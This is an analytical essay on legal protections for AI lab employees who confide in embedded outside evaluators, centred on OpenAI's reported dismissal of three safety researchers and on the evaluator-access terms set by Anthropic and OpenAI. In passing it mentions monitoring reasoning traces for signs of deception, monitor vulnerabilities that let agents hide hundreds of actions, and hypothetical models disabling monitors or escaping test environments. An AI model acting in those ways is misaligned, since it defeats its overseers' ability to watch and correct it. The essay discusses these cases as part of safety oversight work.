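An engineer with a worrying test result can take it to a regulator and sometimes to a newspaper, but few people at either could tell her how serious it is. An outside evaluator usually could, because METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations employ people who study the behaviour of AI models full time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting some of these people work inside their companies. Talking to an evaluator may be the quickest way to find out whether a danger is real, but legislators did not have evaluators in mind when they wrote whistleblower laws.

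### Outside the usual legal protections

California's two whistleblower laws do not protect a report to METR's staff, who are not officials, managers or colleagues even when a developer has given them desks and laptops. The federal trade-secret immunity does not protect such a report either. A private talk with an evaluator is also not a public disclosure under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, because that term means putting information in the public domain.

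ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An OpenAI safety engineer who told Bonta's office about another serious incident could well have legal protection. She would probably have none if she told METR instead, even though METR had investigated the break-in and would understand her sooner. The federal bill, S. 1792, would protect reports to someone who works for the employer and can investigate misconduct. To use that wording, she would have to argue that METR works for OpenAI, which METR, as an independent evaluator, would not want a court to accept.

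Under British law, if an employer authorises a procedure for telling someone outside the company, a disclosure under that procedure counts as one made to the employer, so the worker has to meet only the easiest of the British tests for protection. A developer could make METR a protected recipient for its London staff with a one-paragraph procedure. The EU Directive similarly lets a third party run a company's internal channel. An American developer could promise the same thing in its policies, though staff might have trouble enforcing the promise.

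Where no such procedure exists, an employee who helps an evaluator without the company's permission breaches a confidentiality agreement. Staff therefore need to know exactly what the company permits. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and three of its researchers disagreed about what the company permitted.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and people can read those steps for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a 2025 paper with Jasmine Wang and others that urged developers to keep this reasoning readable. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing models that would reason for longer but write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid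 such designs.

Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

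OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property hidden from outsiders. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with the investigators, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

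METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September, The Information published an article about OpenAI's new model Astra and the company's harder-to-monitor designs. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

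The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, along with OpenAI's comments to the Wall Street Journal.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A breach of trust, because he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels; disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
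| Balesni | Disappearing messages, among other things | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

### What outsiders can and cannot establish

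Neither side seems to dispute that staff used Signal with an outside researcher without OpenAI's approval, or that Korbak's work required him to deal with METR's team. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company. All three say they never shared any with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters. METR has since hired him, which suggests that it believes him, but it had just worked closely with him and is not a neutral judge.

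The company's motive is also in dispute. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three for speaking out, while Balesni wrote that it dismissed them because they put safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press. The timing fits both accounts. An honest leak inquiry would start with people who discussed model designs with outsiders. But those people were also arguing hardest against the designs, so a company that wanted to get rid of its critics would have picked the same three.

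Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the investigators think the researchers shared, whether they found any link to the article in The Information, or how the company treated others who had used Signal for work. OpenAI's account is hardest to follow in Wang's case. Its first statement, which thezvi reproduces, accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. If OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access, it objected to something else she did and has not said publicly what it was.

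The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers continue talking openly with others in the field. They also asked for rules on working with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Later that month, Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties.

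On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, including what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. These are the right questions, but the letter went further than the public evidence in describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside group. The lawmakers also had no power to compel an answer. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, in August, had not mentioned two employees' warnings to executives about poor monitoring of model tests.

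### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for showing a safety document to three outsiders. He says asking outsiders for feedback this way was normal at OpenAI. He believes the real cause was a memo, which he had also sent to board members, warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

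Aschenbrenner at least knew what he was accused of. He could describe the document in public, so outsiders could judge whether OpenAI's planning dates were really secret. As thezvi points out, this made OpenAI look worse, and the experience may have influenced how the company handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, saying less has not helped OpenAI much, since most outsiders who commented still believed the researchers, by thezvi's count. Current staff also cannot learn from those dismissals what to avoid.

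Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they edited a document before showing it to someone outside. They may have done this well, but the person who wants to share a document is also deciding whether it is safe to share, and a manager who reads it later may disagree. If a second person had checked each document and recorded the decision, there would have been much less to dispute.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

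On 15 October 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's dismissals, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. It gave them company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged employees to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access excluded model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information.

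This is much easier for an employee to follow than a general instruction to protect sensitive information. She may talk to six known people about anything outside three named subjects, without having to work out whether each fact is secret.

Excluding architecture leaves a serious gap, though. Customer data and legal advice seldom show whether a model is dangerous, but the model's design may determine whether anyone can monitor it. If Balesni had worked at Anthropic and worried about a similar design there, he could not have explained it to METR. Anthropic says that architecture details carry a high risk of leaking. That is a fair reason to withhold the detailed design, but a poor one to withhold the fact that a model with a new design writes down fewer of its reasoning steps. Anthropic should say explicitly that staff may describe such effects.

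Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

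These differences also affect staff. An employee who tells METR about an ignored warning can expect METR to publish its conclusion even if Anthropic dislikes it. If she tells an evaluator in the lowest tier, Anthropic could stop the public from ever hearing about the warning. A developer should therefore tell its employees which tier an evaluator is in before they speak to it.

The terms are also new, and the companies did not offer them readily. The Indian Express reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. METR's website lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of Anthropic's August risk report. But METR had been publishing such reviews for a year, so these are not much evidence of what the new access adds.

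Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. US law also forbids an insured bank to dismiss an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a suspected violation or a serious danger to the public, and no such law covers people who talk to METR.

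### Private staff interviews

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

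When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. These employees are the right people to explain how a test worked, but they may also have approved decisions that a more junior colleague thinks were wrong. Evaluators also need to be able to speak to that colleague without her manager present.

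US workplace-safety law has allowed government inspectors to question employees privately since 1970, because few workers will describe a dangerous machine in front of the person who told them to use it. An AI company also worries that an evaluator might take a valuable secret to a rival. The Indian Express mentions that one measure under discussion was to have the developer's own employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. An observer may well prevent leaks and could reasonably sit in while evaluators inspect source code, but would make honest answers much less likely in an interview about whether managers ignored a warning.

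OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, from 21 July to 11 August, shows that outsiders can get substantial access without this kind of privacy. Each group sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and they used OpenAI devices that stayed there. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which METR and Redwood could not then disclose independently.

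These limits probably did little harm to a search for software flaws, since an exploit either works or doesn't. They would be much more damaging to an inquiry into why nobody had fixed a known flaw, because the evidence would come mainly from people.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce and included protocols for discussions with employees. It came six weeks after the dismissals and partly meets the three researchers' request for clear rules. But the protocols govern embedded assessments, and Balesni's exchange with Greenblatt about an industry-wide proposal was not one, so they probably would not have helped him.

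Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. They may speak only to employees OpenAI authorises, though they can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

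Suppose an engineer outside the authorised group knows that a model tried to disable a monitor in a test that Apollo has not seen. If she approaches an Apollo researcher, he has to stop her and contact OpenAI, which may then learn or guess who she is. OpenAI might well add her to the authorised group. But if she went to Apollo because her manager had told her to forget about the test, she will probably not risk being identified. The arrangement may work for technical explanations, but it gives a worried employee no confidential way to reach an assessor.

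According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is defensible because an engineer may misremember a test, and Apollo should not publish gossip as a finding. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But when the only evidence is what several employees remember of a meeting, OpenAI can keep their account out of the report by declining to attest to it.

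Transluce's terms are narrower in some ways. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

OpenAI defends the programme as a first phase in a field with no agreed standards. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is fair for a pilot, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and an employee can normally speak to a colleague without asking the company first. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support him on staff contact.

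The evaluators had limited power to demand more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access. Apollo then accepted OpenAI's limits and called the pilot an ambitious first step. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their judgements in writing and redacting the Hugging Face report. This was probably sensible, since a developer that invites nobody reveals even less. But employees who confide in an evaluator should know that it may also be considering whether developers will invite it again.

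### A rule that staff could follow

A workable rule could fit on one page. The draft below takes Anthropic's approach of permitting everything except the subjects it lists, and adds clauses for the problems that came up at OpenAI.

1. You may speak to anyone on the published list of approved evaluators, whether or not they or your manager have asked you to.
2. You may discuss anything that bears on the safety of our models, except customers' data, legal advice and the technical details of model architecture. You may always describe how a design affects safety.
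3. Use the shared evaluation workspace, or meet in person. Do not use personal phones or accounts.
4. The workspace keeps all messages and files for two years. Evaluators keep their own notes of private interviews, and the company may not read them.
5. If you are unsure, ask the evaluation contact, who will answer in writing within one working day. You may rely on the answer even if it turns out to be wrong.
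6. If you share something excluded by mistake, report it within one working day of noticing. The company will not punish an honest mistake.

The list of approved people in the first clause covers the evaluators' staff, not the developer's. A company has good reason to vet the evaluators' staff and have them sign confidentiality agreements. But if it also chooses which of its employees they may meet, it controls much of the evidence they see.

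The list should also give each evaluator's project and dates. Greenblatt was the chief scientist of one nonprofit, then a contractor for another, and later its employee. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a policy proposal with Greenblatt, while Korbak dealt with him over the Hugging Face logs. Honest people could easily have lost track of who could tell Greenblatt what. Researchers who are not evaluators, such as those working with Balesni on the industry-wide proposal, need separate written permission that names the subject.

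To decide which subjects staff may discuss with outside evaluators, a developer can sort material by sensitivity as it does for disclosures to a regulator, then add a few exclusions. A colleague trained for the task should check any document before staff share it outside the company. Staff can't have spoken answers reviewed in advance, so the exclusions have to be few enough to remember.

Disappearing messages are a common precaution, as Korbak says, because someone who steals a phone can't read messages that have been deleted from it. But deleting messages also destroys evidence. When OpenAI suspected a leak, it could not tell whether a deleted message had contained a secret, and the researchers could not prove that it hadn't. OpenAI would have had less reason to ask anyone to unlock a personal phone if it had provided a workspace suited to the job.

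If managers can read every record in the workspace, staff will not criticise them there, so under the draft the evaluator keeps the notes of private interviews. If a company suspected a leak in an interview, it could ask an outside lawyer acceptable to both sides to read the notes and say only whether they contained excluded information.

The clause on mistakes will be the hardest for a developer to accept. Suppose an engineer is explaining to METR why an agent ignored an instruction, and she accidentally names a confidential component of the model's architecture. She reports it the next morning, METR deletes the detail from its notes, and the company gives her training. Dismissing her would teach her colleagues to answer METR's questions as briefly as possible and hide their own mistakes. The clause would not protect someone who deliberately sent METR the design or who made the same mistake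 every week.

Nobody can tell an honest mistake from a deliberate leak unless the company states its accusation. A company that punishes an employee over contact with an evaluator should tell her in writing what she disclosed, to whom, and which clause she broke. If the details are secret, the company should put them in an annex that she can show to her lawyer. OpenAI could have done this for Korbak, Balesni and Wang without telling the public anything. The developer should also put its promise not to retaliate in its contract with the evaluator, and let the evaluator publish that an employee lost her job after speaking to it.

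## Whether reporting channels and protections work

Each of the four views on disclosure depends on a belief about how people behave. Settling concerns inside the company makes sense only if managers act on what staff tell them, and a right to report to government is worth little if employers can punish people for using it. Researchers have tested some of these beliefs, mostly by studying fraud.

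In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied how a government office could attract useful tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American support group, and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and include those of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, and John Barnett, who complained about production faults at Boeing.

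For each case, the researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what happened next. They gave a range where the sources left a question open. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and three cases are unclear, so the range is 57 to 67 per cent.

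The main weakness, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that these lists contain famous people whose warnings had some effect. The sample can't show why some people speak and others keep quiet, or why some warnings fail. Retaliation also helps make a case famous, so their figure for it is probably too high for whistleblowers in general.

### Who comes forward, and where they go first

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC, whose jobs include looking for fraud. The sample was drawn from shareholder lawsuits, so it excludes frauds that nobody discovered and problems that companies fixed before anyone sued.

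Companies may fix many problems internally, because most people who report misconduct tell their employer. In a 2011 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit research group, 2 per cent of those who had reported misconduct had reported it only outside the company. In Beri and Baker's sample, half reported outside first, and at least 83 per cent eventually did so. The difference probably comes from the sampling, since people rarely become famous for raising a concern that a manager quickly settles.

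The evidence from technology companies is thinner. AIWI has published 22 cases from AI developers and other large technology firms, chosen from more than 70. Six involve named people, such as Frances Haugen and Daniel Kokotajlo, and AIWI found that they tried internal channels first. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI claims that in each of these 16 the internal channel was missing, inadequate or part of the problem. It used public sources and did not ask the companies, so it is unlikely to have established this in every case.

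### Whether companies act on reports

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, the firm that runs Anthropic's anonymous line, and used them to study hotline use at American public companies. In results they published between 2018 and 2020, companies whose use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less to settle them. Heavier use was also associated with smaller government fines.

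Many reports do not necessarily mean that a company has more wrongdoing than its rivals. But the study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage complaints and stay out of court. In that case, giving a badly run company a hotline would change little.

Most hotline reports are also not about dangerous products. Mitratech's *Global Focus on Hotline Program Management Intensifies as Workplace Risks Shift* (2026) analyses nearly 50,000 reports from 2025. Over half concerned workplace conduct, and 41 per cent of those were general enquiries, often about what the rules allowed. Reports about AI, privacy and cybersecurity rose by 34 per cent, but more than two-thirds of them were about privacy. A company could handle these kinds of reports well and still mishandle a report about a model that disables its monitor.

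People who have had trouble with their employers give a much bleaker account. In 2013 Public Concern at Work, a British charity now called Protect, and the University of Greenwich analysed 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line. In 74 per cent, the caller said that nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and in 60 per cent management had not responded at all. People whose managers fix the problem have no reason to call an advice line, so these figures exaggerate how often reports fail. They still suggest that when a report fails, it is usually because management did not respond.

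Acting on a report about a model also requires someone who understands the model. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said its whistleblowing staff could consult the company's AI experts in confidence. xAI listed no source of technical expertise and said management had to approve an investigation before it could start. xAI has also told the institute that no approval is necessary, so either its rules changed or one of the answers was wrong.

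### Retaliation and the law

Estimates of how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. Dyck and his colleagues found that 82 per cent of employees who publicly accused large companies of fraud under their own names lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In the British advice-line cases, 15 per cent of callers said their employer had dismissed them.

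The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the successor to the Ethics Resource Center, surveys American workers generally. Among those who had reported misconduct, 22 per cent said they had suffered retaliation in 2013, 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. The group counts mild forms of retaliation, such as being ignored by a supervisor, as well as dismissal. Changes in the survey, or in what workers regard as retaliation, probably explain much of the rise, since employers' behaviour surely did not worsen that much in seven years.

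Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that a third of more than 1,000 Americans would not report misconduct because they feared the consequences. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it had an interest in a high number, but the figure is close to one from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative. According to Mondaq's *Increased Anonymous Reporting Is A Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, the Initiative's 2023 survey found that 72 per cent of workers who saw misconduct reported it, so 28 per cent did not.

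Legal protection has a poor record of helping whistleblowers after retaliation. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower rules. Only 3.6 per cent of whistleblowers won at the first stage, an investigation by the Department of Labor, and 6.5 per cent won on appeal to an administrative judge. Many lost because they had missed a deadline or the law did not cover them. Some others settled, so the share who got something was higher than these figures. The federal AI bill, S. 1792, would send workers' complaints through the same department and seems to set a similarly short deadline.

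Whistleblowers who win their cases may not recover their careers. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, brought two legal cases and won both. He received about £10,000 and, by AIWI's account, is still unemployed. Whistleblower laws may still be useful because they may deter employers from retaliating, but nobody can count any dismissals they prevent.

There is better evidence that the cost of losing a job affects whether people report. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the income lost through dismissal, employees sent federal regulators more complaints about workplace safety. State benefits would not make up for an AI researcher's unvested shares, but the result suggests that protecting equity could encourage reporting as much as a right to sue would.

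Many people protect themselves by reporting anonymously. Mondaq reports that about 52 per cent of American reports in NAVEX's 2025 figures were anonymous, and that companies find such reports harder to investigate and often confirm fewer of them. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. AI staff may find it even harder to stay anonymous. According to one of AIWI's anonymous cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

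### What rewards do

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to a case with penalties above $1 million. In the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. That was up from $60 million the year before but below the $600 million that Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports for 2023, when a single award came to $279 million.

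The number of tips is also misleading. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people sent about 7,000 tips in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 more to the same two people. The table's third column excludes these tips. The table also includes the SEC's enforcement actions, taken from The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

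| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two people | Awards | Recipients | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 11,000 | $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 25,000 | 11,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 15,000 | $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | – | $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Awards usually come years after the tip, so dividing one column by another would be misleading. The last column, total penalties and repayments, may matter most to future whistleblowers because awards depend on what the agency collects. That total fell from $17.9 billion in 2025 to about $1.1 billion in 2026.

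These figures don't show whether money brings better reports, because there is no comparable agency without rewards. As a partial substitute, Dyck and his colleagues compared healthcare with other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often use the act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere, and the researchers saw no sign that the healthcare cases were more often baseless. Healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

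A 2021 paper by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos has a stronger design. It covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. Federal appeals courts in different regions had interpreted the act differently, and some rulings made it easier for whistleblowers to collect rewards. After such rulings, people in those regions filed more lawsuits, and the Justice Department investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the cases and settled a larger share. If most of the extra lawsuits had been baseless, those shares should have fallen. This is good evidence that rewards can bring in useful reports, at least when the subject is fraud and a government department checks each case.

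Small rewards may discourage reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 people what they would do in imaginary cases of misconduct. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, offering a small reward could produce fewer reports than offering nothing. What people say they would do is weak evidence, and Beri and Baker describe the wider experimental research on this point as conflicting. But at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have a moral motive, so an AI scheme should take the risk seriously.

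Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, relying mainly on other people's research. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied used a process that could have paid them. They argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed, because a company that expects a fine even when it behaves well has no reason to behave well. That is right about deterrence, but reviewing false tips still takes staff time. The SEC refused awards to 275 people in 2025 and barred five for frivolous claims. Whistleblower lawyers now say that AI is causing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

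A percentage also fits AI law badly. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the state paid whistleblowers 30 per cent, the most anyone could earn from one violation would be $300,000, while Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, even a 10 per cent share of the largest fine would be $60 million. (Neither law pays rewards at present.)

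Rewards that grow with the penalty may also tempt people to wait while the violation gets worse. The SEC cut eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, but a smaller award would not undo the release of a dangerous model during the delay. An AI scheme could instead replace the pay and equity that a whistleblower loses. That would cover the researchers with the most to lose without paying them more for waiting.

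### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

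Someone reporting an aviation safety problem sends NASA a form with her name on it. Analysts read it and may call her with questions. They then remove everything that identifies her and return the part of the form with her name, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported. NASA keeps no copy of her name and adds the anonymous version to a public database. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

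The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. It also gives reporters a limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident;
- it did not show that she was unfit or unqualified to fly;
- the FAA has not found another violation by her in the past five years;
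- she sent her report within ten days.

Reports about crimes and accidents have no such protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. Its alerts have led airports to change confusing signs and markings, chart makers to correct charts, and airlines to correct procedures. But because reporting is voluntary, the database can't be used to measure how common a problem is. NASA also can't make anyone act on the reports. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

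AI developers have near misses that would suit such a system. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI founder Karl Koch said that at least one leading company, which he did not name, had no working system for monitoring misuse for three or four weeks after a major release. If the account is accurate, other developers could have learned from the failure without knowing whose it was. An engineer might also be more willing to report that her own mistake let an agent out of its test environment if she knew nobody would use the report against her.

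Two parts of the aviation model, immunity and anonymised reports, would be hard to copy. The FAA can offer immunity because it controls the pilot's licence. AI engineers have no such licence and fear penalties from their employer, so a law or a binding promise from the company would have to protect their jobs. Removing names protects reporters' identities well when thousands of pilots land at the same airport each week, but much less well when only four people ran a test. An AI equivalent of NASA's reporting programme would have to hold some reports back until it could publish several similar ones together, and send urgent warnings privately.

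### What AI staff know about their own channels

Koch described early results from a survey of staff at the leading AI companies. Among respondents whose employers said they had a whistleblowing policy, 55 per cent did not know it existed. The vast majority had received no training. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that government would understand their concerns or act on them. About half doubted they could tell a serious risk from a minor one.

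AIWI distributed the survey mainly through its own network, and people who already worried about their employer were probably more likely to answer. Koch estimates that the group working on the most serious risks may number only a few thousand worldwide, so the sample is unlikely to be large. The percentages are therefore rough. Respondents' ignorance of company policy is still the most believable finding, because they had little reason to exaggerate it. Some were unsure whether they could even take a concern to the board.

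That uncertainty has also affected outside testers. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He asked friends for advice and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. By his account, OpenAI removed him from the project for doing so.

AIWI is running a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. As of June 2026, it was still collecting answers. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only insiders could easily answer, and AIWI looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete it. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, which is hard to reconcile with looking for those patterns, so a wary employee might reasonably want to know exactly what it records.

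Figures on actual reports would be more useful than surveys, but no leading developer publishes them. AIWI points out that OpenAI's 2026 policy doesn't mention performance measures or regular reports on the channel to the board or staff. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received through the tool it opened in November 2025. More data should come from California, where SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregate information about reports from covered employees each year, starting in 2027.

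### When the danger is uncertain and lawful

The effectiveness of reporting channels is harder to study for AI safety concerns than for fraud, because an auditor or a court can usually establish whether a fraud took place. A warning that a model might deceive its developers may be sensible even if nothing ever goes wrong, and experts may still disagree about it years later. Researchers therefore can't easily count how many such reports were true, and lawsuits and fines will not reveal dangers that arise from legal conduct.

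The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were also surer of what they had seen than the AI staff in Koch's survey. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80 per cent of cases it was still going on. The AI staff were often unsure whether they had seen a problem. Waiting is also riskier for AI staff, because an engineer with doubts about a launch may have a week to act. The continuing wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample had typically lasted about three years in the cases where its end could be dated.

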